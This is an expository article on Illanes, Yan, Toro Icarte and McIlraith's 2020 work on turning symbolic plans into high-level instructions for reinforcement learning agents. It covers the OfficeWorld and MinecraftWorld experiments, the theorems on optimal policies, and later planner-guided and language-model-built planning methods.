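# Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning (Illanes, Yan, Toro Icarte and McIlraith, 2020)

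## Background: learning from reward, planning with symbols, and the office example

León Illanes, Xi Yan, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and Sheila McIlraith, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, wrote *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The paper describes a way to give tasks to a machine that learns by trial and error. A user names a goal in symbols, such as "coffee delivered", and a planning program finds a sequence of coarse steps that reaches it. The learner then only has to work out how to carry out each step, and it can keep those skills for the next task.

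The work appeared in four versions. *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) was a short paper with a poster at RLDM, a conference on reinforcement learning and decision making. *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) was a longer version, presented later that year at KR2ML, a NeurIPS workshop on knowledge representation and machine learning. Both turn the plan into a reward machine, a finite-state machine that outputs rewards. The full paper, which appeared at the planning conference ICAPS in 2020, does not use a reward machine and adds formal definitions and theorems. *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning (Abridged)* is a shortened version presented at the 2020 KR2ML workshop.

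### Learning from reward

All four versions use the same small world, OfficeWorld, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues created for the 2018 paper that introduced reward machines, *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. A robot stands in one cell of a grid with walls and can try to move one cell in any of the four cardinal directions. Two cells hold coffee machines, one is the mail room, one is the office, and four more are labeled A, B, C and D. The robot picks up coffee or mail by entering the right cell, and delivers whatever it is carrying by entering the office. Some cells are off limits (in the 2018 paper they hold decorations, which break if the robot steps on them). In the ICAPS version, an ordinary move gives a reward of −1, while stepping onto a forbidden cell or trying to walk through a wall gives −10.

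Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to act well in such a world without being given a description of it. Formally, the agent faces a Markov decision process. A state s contains everything that affects what can happen next. In the office example, this is the robot's cell, what it carries, what it has delivered and which marked places it has visited. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted future rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its undiscounted value, and with γ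 = 1, delay makes no difference.

The agent starts with neither p nor r. Q-learning, the method behind all the ICAPS experiments, gets by without them. It keeps an estimate q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, namely the discounted reward to expect from taking a in s and behaving optimally afterwards. Each step in the world corrects one entry:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_a′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

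The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the best estimate from the next state. The learning rate α, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much of the gap to close. Suppose every entry starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. A robot that walks into a wall receives −10, and the entry for that move in that cell falls to −5. An ordinary step lowers its entry only to −0.5, so the robot will now prefer that step to walking into the wall. To keep exploring, the robot takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

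As Toro Icarte and colleagues explain, this procedure converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Early on the agent acts at random, and if it is rewarded only when both coffee and mail have reached the office, it may take a long time before any estimate reflects the goal. Illanes and colleagues say that some methods need billions of interactions to do better than chance. They contrast this with the great appeal of learning without a model. OpenAI, for example, had recently trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube without giving the learner the physics. But long tasks remain difficult in robotics, where Zhang, Dean and Ramirez-Amaro describe box stacking as a longstanding challenge for reinforcement learning.

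The other complaint is that somebody must program a new reward function for each new task, and in the standard setting the agent then learns that task from scratch. An agent that has learned to deliver coffee starts over when it has to deliver mail, even though it has already found its way to the office thousands of times.

### Skills that last several steps

One remedy is to let the agent learn and reuse stretches of behaviour. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called such a stretch an option and gave it three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition that ends it. In their example of opening a door, the option may start only where there is a door, its policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and it ends when the door is open. Primitive actions also count as options, each lasting one step.

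Illanes and colleagues define an option slightly differently, as a policy, a reward function used only to train that policy, and a set of states in which the option ends. They leave out the starting set, so an option can begin anywhere. A meta-controller, which is itself a policy, chooses which option to run next. It too can learn by Q-learning, but if an option runs for k steps from s to s′, the meta-controller makes a single correction at the end, using the discounted sum of the k rewards in place of r and γ^k in place of γ. (The formula in the ICAPS paper discounts all k rewards by γ^(k−1), apparently a slip for γ^(t−1); with γ = 1 the two agree.) With γ = 1, a walk of twelve clean moves to the office counts as one decision with a reward of −12.

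This shortens the problem a good deal, but someone still has to decide which options to include, and the meta-controller starts without any information about the order in which to use them. OfficeWorld needs seven options: get coffee, get mail, go to the office, and go to each of A, B, C and D. Delivering both items takes three options, and there are 7³ = 343 possible sequences of three. Only two are sensible, getting the coffee and mail in either order and then going to the office. A person sees this at once, knowing that you must have coffee before you can deliver it, and classical planning is a way to write that knowledge down.

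### Planning with symbols

A classical planner uses a description of the world made up of propositions, which are statements that are either true or false, such as `have-coffee` or `delivered-mail`. A planning state is the set S of propositions that are true. An action has preconditions, which are propositions that must be true (pre⁺) or false (pre⁻) before it, and effects, which are propositions it makes true (eff⁺) or false (eff⁻). If the preconditions hold in S, the action leads to the state (S ∖ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺, and propositions not among the effects keep their truth values.

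In OfficeWorld, `get-coffee` has no preconditions and makes `have-coffee` true. The action `deliver-coffee` requires `have-coffee`; it makes `delivered-coffee` and `at-office` true and `have-coffee` false. The mail actions follow the same pattern. A task is an initial state plus a goal, which lists the propositions that must be true and those that must be false at the end. For the errand that serves as the running example, the initial state is empty and the goal is that `delivered-coffee` and `delivered-mail` are both true. A sequential plan is a fixed order of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that leads from the initial state to the goal. Here is the one that Illanes and colleagues use, with the planning state after each action:

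| Action | True afterwards |
|---|---|
| `get-coffee` | `have-coffee` |
| `get-mail` | `have-coffee`, `have-mail` |
| `deliver-coffee` | `have-mail`, `delivered-coffee`, `at-office` |
| `deliver-mail` | `delivered-coffee`, `delivered-mail`, `at-office` |

Planning required no trial and error. In the RLDM version, Illanes and colleagues used an existing planner, Fast Downward, which produces good plans quickly. To request a different task, a user only has to write a different goal. The weakness is that a planner can use only what its model contains, and somebody has to write that model. The model in the table, for example, does not include cells, walls or distances.

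How much that matters depends on the world. *PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) tested a planner without any learning. In a small taxi game where every action succeeds and the shortest plan is the best one, the planner earned the most consistently high reward. When the game was changed to give a bonus for passing through one corner, which its model left out, the planner never went there. In a larger grid, where the model left out bumpers that carried a penalty, the planner came last, behind an ordinary Q-learner.

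A sequential plan has a smaller defect, which shows even when the model is right. The plan in the table puts coffee first. If the robot happens to start beside the mail room, it must walk away from the mail, fetch the coffee and come back. On the 2019 RLDM poster the authors drew the two routes side by side to make the point that perfect low-level skills do not help here, since the waste is in the order. Nothing in the task requires that order. What the task does require is

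- `get-coffee` before `deliver-coffee`
- `get-mail` before `deliver-mail`

Four actions with these two constraints form a partial-order plan, a set of planning actions with only some orderings imposed. The plan represents every sequence that respects those orderings. Four actions have 24 possible orders, and each constraint halves the number, which leaves six. Two of the six make a separate trip to the office for each item. The other four collect both items first, and the order of their deliveries makes no difference on the grid because the robot hands over everything it carries when it enters the office. The remaining choices are whether to make one trip or two and which item to fetch first. The best choices depend on where the robot stands, which a learner can discover but the planner has no access to.

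Other tasks constrain the order of actions less. A plan to visit A, B, C and D in any order has four actions and no ordering constraints, so all 24 orders are allowed. Some planners produce partial-order plans directly. For the RLDM version, Illanes and colleagues instead took a sequential plan from Fast Downward and relaxed it, solving an optimisation problem (a mixed integer linear program) to remove orderings that the plan does not need.

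### Earlier planners with learners, and instructions written by hand

Researchers had been putting planners on top of learners for about twenty years by then. Ryan and Pendrith, in *RL-TOPS*, had already combined reactive planning with learned behaviours that a robot could reuse. Ryan (2002), in *Using Abstract Models of Behaviours to Automatically Generate Reinforcement Learning Hierarchies*, then used a symbolic model to define tasks and break them into parts, and Illanes and colleagues trace their approach to this paper. Ryan's planner had to produce a complete plan, with an instruction for every possible high-level state, and an action's preconditions had to hold for as long as the action ran. Illanes and colleagues drop both requirements. In a 2008 system by Grounds and Kudenko, the planner makes an initial plan and replans when the plan's preconditions fail, while Grzes and Kudenko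 (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, reward the learner for progress along a plan. Both systems guide the learner by changing its reward. Illanes and colleagues use options instead, because a trained option can be reused in a new task.

In PEORL, Yang and colleagues map each step of a symbolic plan to an option, learn how much reward each step brings, and feed those values back to the planner, which looks for a better plan until it can find none. This let their agent find the bonus in the taxi game that the planner alone had missed. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *SDRL*, extended the scheme to learning from images and tested it on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare. Their planner receives no goal from a user and has to look for plans that it expects to bring more reward than the last. Illanes and colleagues have an easier problem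 in this respect, since the user supplies the goal, but they also use the symbolic model as given, without improving it from experience.

In other work, people wrote the instructions instead of a planner. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) annotated each task with a short sequence of named subtasks. In its Minecraft-like crafting world, which the Toronto group later used in its own tests, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood". The learner received no definition of "get wood". It trained one subpolicy for each name and used it in every task whose sketch contained that name, and this alone greatly sped up learning. Without such help, an agent that started by acting at random almost never reached the reward on tasks of four or five subtasks.

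Illanes and colleagues object that an expert must write each sketch from a mental model of the environment, repeating most of the work for every new task. They would have the expert write the model down once and let a planner derive the instructions. For a single task, a sketch surely takes less work, because it is only a list of names, whereas a symbolic model needs preconditions, effects and, for each action, a condition that the agent can detect in the environment. Writing the model saves work when one environment has many tasks. Their ICAPS paper also contributes a formal definition of the problem, which they call taskable reinforcement learning. The environment has fixed dynamics, and the user sets a new task just by naming a new goal.

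## How a user's goal becomes a reward function

Q-learning requires a numeric reward after every step, but a user who asks for coffee and mail doesn't supply any. Illanes and colleagues use two definitions to produce these rewards. Definition 1 describes what the builder of an environment has to provide once, and Definition 2 turns each goal a user names into a reward function.

A taskable environment is a tuple E = ⟨S, A, r, p, γ, P, L, R⟩. The first five entries form an ordinary Markov decision process with states S and actions A. P is a set of propositions, and the labelling function L gives the set of propositions true in each low-level state. R is the goal reward, a bonus for finishing a task.

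In OfficeWorld, P contains fourteen propositions. Four concern the items: `have-coffee`, `have-mail`, `delivered-coffee` and `delivered-mail`. The office and locations A, B, C and D have two each. For example, `at-A` is true while the robot is at A, and `visited-A` is true if it has ever been there. The propositions don't include the robot's exact cell, so a robot in one unmarked cell can have the same label as a robot at the other end of the building.

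A final-state goal task is a pair ⟨G⁺, G⁻⟩ of propositions that must be true and propositions that must be false at the end. A low-level state g is a goal state if G⁺ ⊆ L(g) and G⁻ ∩ L(g) = ∅. The task changes the original decision process in two ways. Goal states become terminal, meaning that every action taken in one leaves the agent where it is. And the reward for a step from s to s′ becomes

- r(s, a, s′) + R, if s′ is a goal state and s ≠ s′
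- 0, if s′ is a goal state and s = s′
- r(s, a, s′), otherwise.

So the agent receives R once, on arrival, and nothing afterwards.

For the errand, the user writes ⟨{`delivered-coffee`, `delivered-mail`}, ∅⟩. Suppose the robot holds both items and the office is twelve clean moves away, with R = 0 and γ = 1. The robot receives −1 for each move, including the one that takes it into the office. Both propositions are then true, so the task ends with a total reward of −12. If the robot had left the coffee behind, only `delivered-mail` would become true at the office, and the robot would keep receiving −1s.

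### When the best policy reaches the goal

Whether an agent that maximizes this reward reaches the goal depends on r, γ and R. Illanes and colleagues call a policy proper if it reaches a goal state with probability 1 from every state. They state three theorems about the optimal policy.

| | Reward per step, r | γ | R | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | always negative | 1 | 0 | proper, with the lowest expected cost |
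| Theorem 2 | always 0 | below 1 | 1 | proper, with the fewest expected steps |
| Theorem 3 | always 0 | 1 | 1 | highest probability of reaching the goal |

Theorems 1 and 2 also assume that at least one proper policy exists.

OfficeWorld, where every step gives −1 or −10, fits Theorem 1 if γ = 1 and R = 0. Under an improper policy, there is some state from which the robot has a positive chance, perhaps 1%, of never reaching the goal. In those runs it receives a reward of −1 or −10 at every step forever, and γ = 1 does not shrink the later rewards, so the policy's expected total from that state is −∞. A proper policy reaches the goal in a finite number of steps on average, so its expected total is finite and therefore higher, which means the optimal policy must be proper. A proper policy's expected total is the expected cost of the trip with a minus sign, so maximizing the reward minimizes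 the cost.

The assumption that a proper policy exists is strong because it covers every state, including states that the robot never needs to enter. For example, the goal ⟨{`delivered-coffee`}, {`visited-A`}⟩ is to deliver coffee without visiting A. Once the robot has visited A, `visited-A` stays true permanently, so the robot can no longer achieve the goal. No policy is therefore proper, and Theorem 1 does not apply, even though the task is sensible for a robot that has not yet visited A.

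Discounting also breaks the guarantee. Illanes et al. warn that with negative rewards and γ below 1, an agent may prefer a small penalty forever to a large penalty now. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the only way to the goal leads over a cell with a penalty of 20, the agent therefore stays where it is. Crossing later does not help, because waiting k steps and then crossing brings a total penalty of at least 10 + 10 · 0.9^k, which is always more than 10. With γ = 1, the total penalty for waiting eventually exceeds any fixed penalty, so the agent crosses. A large enough R would also make it cross, but choosing R would require knowing beforehand how large the penalty on the way to the goal may be.

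Positive rewards can also distract the agent. If each visit to A earned a reward, the robot might keep visiting A and never finish. A time limit can have the same effect as discounting. Illanes et al. stopped training episodes after 1,000 steps, but waiting that long in OfficeWorld brings a total penalty of 1,000, while the largest single penalty is 10, so the robot would not benefit from giving up.

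Theorem 2 is only partly right. With r = 0 and R = 1, a run that arrives on step T earns γ^(T−1). In OfficeWorld moves are deterministic, so a fixed route always has the same length, and the shortest route earns the most. Where chance plays a part, the claim about expected steps is false. The paper does not discuss this, but a small example is enough. Let γ = 0.9 and compare two routes:

- One always takes 10 steps. It is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39.
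- The other takes 1 step or 100 steps with equal chance. It is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.9⁹⁹, about 0.50.

The optimal policy takes the gamble, even though the gamble averages 50.5 steps and the alternative averages 10. Discounting already makes a reward ten steps away much smaller, so arriving very late loses little more than arriving fairly late, while arriving immediately gains a lot. The rest of the theorem still holds in any finite world, because a policy that gets stuck away from the goal earns 0 from there, when a proper policy would have earned something. In the abridged version, Illanes and colleagues claim only that the agent reaches the goal, not that it does so in the fewest steps. A designer who wants the lowest average time in a random world can use Theorem 1, with a reward of −1 for every step and no discount.

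Theorem 3 uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if a run reaches the goal and 0 if it does not, so the expected reward is the probability of reaching the goal. This does not require a proper policy, which makes it suitable for worlds where failure is sometimes unavoidable. The drawback is that the reward does not depend on how long a run takes. In OfficeWorld, a robot on the coffee-and-mail errand can recover from any wrong move, so the correct estimate is 1 for every move in every state before the goal. Even a Q-learner that has learned these values perfectly cannot use them to choose between moves, and if it always breaks ties the same way, it can pace back and forth forever.

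### Each skill is a small goal

Definition 2 also supplies the rewards for training the options. A symbolic model consists of a planning domain with propositions P and a function α that links each planning action to a condition on those propositions. Each condition has the same form as a user's goal, so it defines a reward function in the same way. The option ends when the agent reaches a state that meets the condition. For `get-coffee`, the condition is ⟨{`have-coffee`}, ∅⟩, so with R = 0 the robot learns the way to a coffee machine that gives the highest total reward.

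Illanes and colleagues deliberately left coffee out of the condition for `deliver-coffee`, which is ⟨{`at-office`}, ∅⟩. `deliver-mail` has the same condition, so one option serves both actions, and `visit-office` can use it too. Nine planning actions therefore need only seven options. Had they used `delivered-coffee` instead, the robot would have had to learn the walk to the office once with coffee and again with mail. An empty-handed robot running the coffee skill would also have had to learn to fetch coffee first, even though the plan already puts `get-coffee` before `deliver-coffee`.

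Splitting the work this way is safe only if the options have the effects specified in the symbolic model. Illanes et al. call a symbolic model consistent if, whenever an action's preconditions hold, the optimal policy for its option ends with probability 1 and changes the propositions exactly as the planning action specifies. If the option starts in state sᵢ and ends in sₜ, then L(sₜ) must equal (L(sᵢ) ∖ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺. Their guarantees about following a plan depend on consistency. They acknowledge that it is hard to establish, since it depends on what optimal policies do in a possibly complex world, and they assume it only in their proofs.

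Even OfficeWorld doesn't meet a strict reading of the definition. If a robot carrying both coffee and mail runs `deliver-coffee`, it also delivers the mail and makes `visited-office` true, but the action lists neither effect. `get-coffee` lists no negative effects, but a robot that leaves the office to get coffee makes `at-office` false. These unlisted effects help or make no difference in the coffee-and-mail errand, but in the paper's Minecraft-like world, unlisted effects can undo earlier work.

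### What a named goal leaves out

In the slides for their ICAPS talk, Illanes and colleagues gave two reasons why reinforcement learning is hard to use correctly: "specifying a reward is hard", and the "value alignment problem" of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. Their method helps with the first. A user is much less likely to make a mistake in a list of two propositions than in a reward function, and under the conditions of Theorem 1 the agent cannot do better by avoiding the task.

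The goal constrains only the state in which the run ends. What happens on the way matters only if r rewards or penalizes it, and the environment's designer, not the user, chose r. For example, the penalty for stepping on a forbidden cell is 10, so the robot will step on one whenever that saves more than nine steps. Theorems 2 and 3 require r = 0 everywhere, which removes even that penalty. The user cannot rule out stepping on forbidden cells with G⁻ either, because none of the fourteen propositions indicates whether the robot has done so. The same goes for anything else the designer did not think of, such as spilled coffee or a person in the corridor.

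Another possible source of error is the step from ordinary language to a formal goal. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six language models translate informal goals written by video game testers into PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which many planners take as input. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some of the failures came from ambiguous wording. In taskable reinforcement learning, such a mistake would waste the agent's training on the wrong task.

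### Who writes the model

The only reason given against planning on the same slides is that it needs a model. In the ICAPS paper, people wrote the whole model, including the labelling function. Later researchers have tried to work with a worse model or have a machine produce it.

Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, describe a household robot that must pick up a red key, recharge, open a red door and go to a spot in the room behind it. The user's model has three faults: any key will do, there is no battery, and the door stays open after the robot goes through, when in fact it closes. Their baseline, based on the methods of Illanes and colleagues and of PEORL, never succeeded. It failed because the planning action's effects include both an open door and the robot being in the room, and no state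 has both. This is a little unfair to the ICAPS method, because α would let the modeller name only the second condition. But α does not fix the other faults. A skill that ends when the robot holds a key will fetch the nearest key, which is the wrong one, and without a battery in the model, no step in the plan sends the robot to the charger.

Guan and colleagues require much less of the model. The goal propositions must pick out real goal states, and at least one successful run must make propositions true in the order that some plan gives. From the model they extract landmarks, facts that every plan makes true at some point, such as having a key. They then train several skills for each landmark, and a skill gets less reward if it ends in states where the landmark's other skills also end. For example, one skill may fetch the right key and another the wrong one, and a meta-controller learns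 which to use. The method solved the tasks in all three test environments with high success rates, while every baseline failed.

*Creativity of AI* (Zhuo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) shows that the agent can also learn the planning actions from experience. The agent moves at random until some proposition changes, and each change it observes becomes a planning action. The propositions before the change become the preconditions, and the differences become the effects. In OfficeWorld, with both deliveries as the task, the agent learned a single action that delivers coffee and mail together. This is what happens on the grid, but the handwritten model leaves it out. An important drawback is that the user no longer names a goal. The planner looks for plans that earn more than the last one, so somebody still has to write a reward function (here, a delivery earns 100).

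More recently, researchers have turned to language models and large datasets. In *SPAR* (2025), language models generate planning domains for aerial robots. *UniDomain* (2025) argues that language instructions provide too little information for writing a domain, and describes one learned from large robot-manipulation datasets. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a whole planning model from an ordinary description, runs a planner on it and revises it. The agent found working plans for 95 of 106 test problems. In nine of the eleven failures, the planning model was well formed and the planner found a plan, but the plan did not work in the simulated world. A planner cannot catch such errors because it works only from the planning model. In one task, for instance, the planning models often allowed a robot arm to take a ring from underneath another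 ring. Adding a second language model to check the plans against the description raised the number of successes from 73 to 95.

None of that involves learning low-level skills. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the ICAPS method. A language model reads a game's manual and proposes planning actions, a planner orders them, and reinforcement learning trains a skill for each. After the first successes, the language model compares its proposals with what the agent did and corrects them. In the survival game Craftax-Classic, its proposals originally required 19 pieces of wood before the agent could mine a diamond, when 9 were enough. The agent collected a diamond in 88% of runs, compared with 67% without the corrections and 47% for the best ordinary learner. When the researchers raised the amount of wood needed for a crafting table from two pieces to three, the success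 rate stayed at 87% with corrections but fell below 1% without them.

Zabounidis and colleagues say that taskable reinforcement learning assumes a fixed, high-fidelity model. The model is fixed, but the ICAPS paper requires high fidelity only for its proofs. Zabounidis and colleagues run their own skills in a fixed order, so the learner loses the freedom that a partial-order plan would give it. Like Guan and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues, they also still need propositions chosen in advance and a way to determine from the state which ones are true.

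That part of the work has proved harder to automate, but some papers have attempted it. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues train agents from high-level task specifications without a hand-designed reward function, other domain-specific oracles or a massive dataset. *Autonomous Option Invention for Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2025) goes further by having the agent learn its own abstraction of the state and invent options with symbolic descriptions. A user would then have to express a goal using the distinctions that the agent has learned to make.

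## How a plan guides learning, and how much training it saved

An agent with a goal, a symbolic model and trainable skills must still decide when to run each skill. Illanes and colleagues compare four ways of using a plan to make this decision: seq, pop, seqm and popm.

The simplest method, seq, runs the options in the order of a sequential plan. On the coffee-and-mail errand, the robot runs the coffee option until it holds coffee, then the mail option until it holds mail, and then walks to the office for `deliver-coffee`. Since it is now at the office, the option for `deliver-mail` ends as soon as it starts. Seq has no meta-controller to train, so the robot learns only the options. However, the fixed order can make it walk further than it needs to.

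The second method, pop, follows a partial-order plan. A step becomes available once the robot has completed every step that must come before it, and a meta-controller picks among the available steps. At the start of the errand, the available steps are `get-coffee` and `get-mail`, and the meta-controller learns from the rewards which is better from each cell. For visiting A, B, C and D, an agent that can choose any of the seven options at any time has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible sequences of four options to search, while the partial-order plan allows 24 and seq allows one.

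### Checking the plan during a run

Both methods rely on the model, so if a skill changes something the model leaves out, the next step of the plan may be useless or impossible. The other two methods, seqm and popm, add execution monitoring to seq and pop. During a run, they check which remaining part of the plan still leads to the goal.

To find out, they work backwards from the goal. Take the condition that must hold after an action, remove whatever the action brings about, and add the action's preconditions. The result is what must hold before the action. In symbols, a condition ⟨C⁺, C⁻⟩ becomes

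⟨(C⁺ ∖ eff⁺) ∪ pre⁺, (C⁻ ∖ eff⁻) ∪ pre⁻⟩

provided the action does not undo anything in the condition. (The ICAPS paper instead requires all of the action's effects to be part of the condition. This is apparently a slip, since `deliver-mail` also makes `at-office` true, which is not part of the goal.) Repeating the step for each earlier action gives a condition for every remaining part of the errand's plan:

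| Remaining plan | What must be true now |
|---|---|
| nothing | `delivered-coffee`, `delivered-mail` |
| `deliver-mail` | `delivered-coffee`, `have-mail` |
| `deliver-coffee`, `deliver-mail` | `have-coffee`, `have-mail` |
| `get-mail`, `deliver-coffee`, `deliver-mail` | `have-coffee` |
| the whole plan | no condition |

The monitor follows a rule that Fritz and McIlraith published in 2007. It finds the shortest remaining plan whose condition holds and returns that plan's first action. Suppose somebody takes the coffee while the robot is fetching the mail. Under seq, the robot would continue to the office and deliver only the mail. With monitoring, it goes back for coffee, because it has mail but no coffee and only the whole plan still works.

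Monitoring can also skip steps that have become unnecessary. This makes little difference on the errand, because an option whose condition already holds ends immediately. For popm, the check must cover every order the plan allows, and Illanes and colleagues use a 2011 method by Muise, McIlraith and Beck that does this without listing them all.

### The learning loop

All four methods fit into one procedure, Algorithm 1 in the ICAPS paper:

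1. Before training starts, the planner produces a plan.
2. Whenever no option is running, the plan supplies the steps that may come next.
3. The meta-controller picks one of these steps, based on the full low-level state. (Under seq there is only one to pick.)
4. The policy of the chosen option picks a move, and the environment returns a reward and a new state.
5. Every option updates its estimates from that move, including the options that are not running.
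6. If the running option has ended, the meta-controller updates its estimate for that choice, using the total reward since the option started. The plan marks the step as done, and the loop returns to step 2. Otherwise it returns to step 4.

In step 5, each move can improve several skills (seven in OfficeWorld). Q-learning updates a skill as if the robot will next take the best action for that skill, whatever it actually does, so the robot can improve one skill while running another. For example, if it crosses the mail room on the way to the coffee machine, it also learns something about fetching mail.

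The learner stores its estimates less efficiently. It keeps a separate table entry for every state, and a state includes nine facts besides the robot's position (four about the items and five about visited places), so each position has up to 2⁹ = 512 states. The robot has to learn the route to the coffee machine separately for each combination of these facts, although the route is the same whether or not it has visited A.

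### What the theorems guarantee

Illanes and colleagues compare their methods with two baselines, plain Q-learning on individual moves (ql) and the standard use of options (hrl), in which a meta-controller can choose any option at any time. Restricting the choices can rule out the best policy, so hrl, pop and seq can at most achieve a hierarchically optimal policy, which is the best policy that the given options and restrictions allow.

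Theorem 4 states that the hierarchically optimal policies for hrl, pop and seq reach the goal with probability 1 if the model is consistent and the plan leads from the starting state to the goal. A model is consistent if the skills do exactly what the planning actions describe. The theorem applies to negative rewards with γ = 1 and R = 0, and to zero rewards with R = 1. In the proof, running the plan's options in order is certain to reach the goal, and all three methods allow it. A policy that might miss the goal is worth less, so it cannot be the best.

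With zero rewards and γ below 1, however, a policy that might miss the goal can be worth more than one that always reaches it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent has to cross a ravine. It can spend nine steps fetching a rope and then cross safely in one, or it can jump immediately, which works half the time and otherwise leaves it at the bottom forever. Fetching the rope is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and jumping is worth 0.5, so the best hrl policy jumps. The model can still be consistent, because consistency only covers actions whose preconditions hold, and crossing has the rope as a precondition. Under pop and seq, the agent fetches the rope because the plan puts that first. This problem does not occur with negative rewards and γ = 1.

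Theorem 5 ranks the best policies under the same assumptions:

best policy overall ≥ best for hrl ≥ best for pop ≥ best for seq

Each method allows only some of the policies allowed by the one before it, so the best available policy can stay the same or get worse. For example, using options can lead to a longer route in OfficeWorld, which has two coffee machines. Suppose one is three moves away but fifteen from the office, and the other is five moves away and seven from the office. The coffee option is trained only to reach coffee in as few moves as possible, so the robot takes the nearer machine and needs 18 moves in total instead of 12. Moving from hrl to pop rules out any route that does not fit the planner's chosen plan, and moving from pop to seq also removes the choice of order.

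The theorem ranks the methods by the best policy each can reach, not by how quickly the agent finds it. Fewer choices usually mean faster learning. The ranking also leaves out seqm and popm. Illanes and colleagues note that the best policy with monitoring can be better than the best for hrl, but can also be worse than the best for seq. For example, skipping a step could lengthen the route if that step would have opened a door to a shortcut.

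### The 2020 experiments

The researchers tested the methods in OfficeWorld and in MinecraftWorld, the crafting game from Andreas and colleagues. Each world had four tasks, ordered roughly from easy to hard, and the agent trained on each task for 5 million steps. Training episodes started in random states and ended at the goal or after 1,000 steps. When the agent moved to a new task, it kept its options but started a new meta-controller. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and tested the current policy from fixed starting states, ten in OfficeWorld and five in MinecraftWorld.

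They give exact figures for the last OfficeWorld task:

| Method | Kept from earlier tasks | Training steps on this task | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| pop | options | 70,000 | about 10 steps longer than optimal |
| hrl | options | at least 1,800,000 | similar; later about 5 steps longer than optimal |
| ql | nothing | 3,850,000 | optimal |

The figures of 70,000 steps for pop and 3.85 million for Q-learning measure different levels of quality, and pop's 70,000 steps came after 15 million steps of training on the three earlier tasks. Q-learning started from nothing, so its steps include learning to find its way around. The comparison therefore does not show that pop learned the task 55 times faster, or that it would be quicker for somebody who needs only this one task. Illanes and colleagues say that their approach does better "once the option policies are sufficiently well trained", and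 in the introduction they claim a speed-up of up to an order of magnitude over standard reinforcement learning.

The fair comparison is with hrl, because it also kept its options and had the same 15 million steps to train them. It needed about 26 times as many steps as pop to reach similar quality. The main difference between the two is the plan, although they may also have practised their options in different places during the earlier tasks. This is strong evidence that the plan saves training when the skills already exist. But hrl eventually found slightly shorter routes than pop, so the saving came with some loss of quality.

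The source of pop's ten extra steps is unclear. A year later, Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues used the Toronto group's code in *RePReL*, where the last office task was to visit A, B, C and D. If the last task was the same in 2020, a plan without ordering constraints would have allowed the best route, so the extra steps would probably reflect incomplete learning, not a restriction in the plan.

MinecraftWorld was much harder, partly because the model did not match the world. When an agent carrying wood walks through a tool bench, the wood turns into a plank, even if the agent needs the wood for something else. In this domain, seq gave reasonable results after very little training, but pop did no better than hrl. With monitoring added, popm did much better than pop but still did not converge to high-quality policies. In OfficeWorld, where accidents do less harm, seqm was only slightly more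 stable than seq.

The most restricted method, seq, did well where the more flexible pop failed. Theorem 5 does not rule this out, because it assumes a consistent model and does not account for learning time. Illanes and colleagues do not explain the result. One likely reason is that pop has to learn an order from episodes that often fail by accident, while seq has no order to learn. Kokel and colleagues read the 2020 results as showing that seq did best in all the experiments, which is partly why they chose it as their baseline.

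Illanes and colleagues also gave the plan to the baselines through Grzes and Kudenko's plan-based reward shaping. The agent receives a bonus whenever it moves to a later state of the plan and loses it when it moves back. The bonus for a step from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the position in the plan of the last matching state. This bonus does not change which policy is optimal. Adding it to ql and hrl had limited effect in MinecraftWorld and no visible effect in OfficeWorld.

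The size of the bonus may explain this. With γ = 1, each completed step of the plan earns 1, which only cancels the cost of one move. A state matches one in the plan only if exactly the same propositions are true in both. Because the delivery actions leave out `visited-office`, the last two states of the errand's plan never occur in the grid, so on a strict reading the whole errand earns a bonus of at most 2.

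### Later planner-guided learners

These 2020 results come from grids small enough for the learner to keep its estimates in tables. Several later methods address weaknesses found in those tests. Kokel and colleagues reduced the number of states by giving each skill only the facts that matter to it, so the robot no longer has to relearn a route after visiting A. Their learner reached the best possible reward on its first office task in under 10,000 steps, while seq and hrl had not done so after 30,000. However, their method requires an expert to specify which facts influence which. *Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (Prabhakar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several agents. When the agents had to deliver both mail and coffee, the extended method was the only one tested that had any success within 3 million steps.

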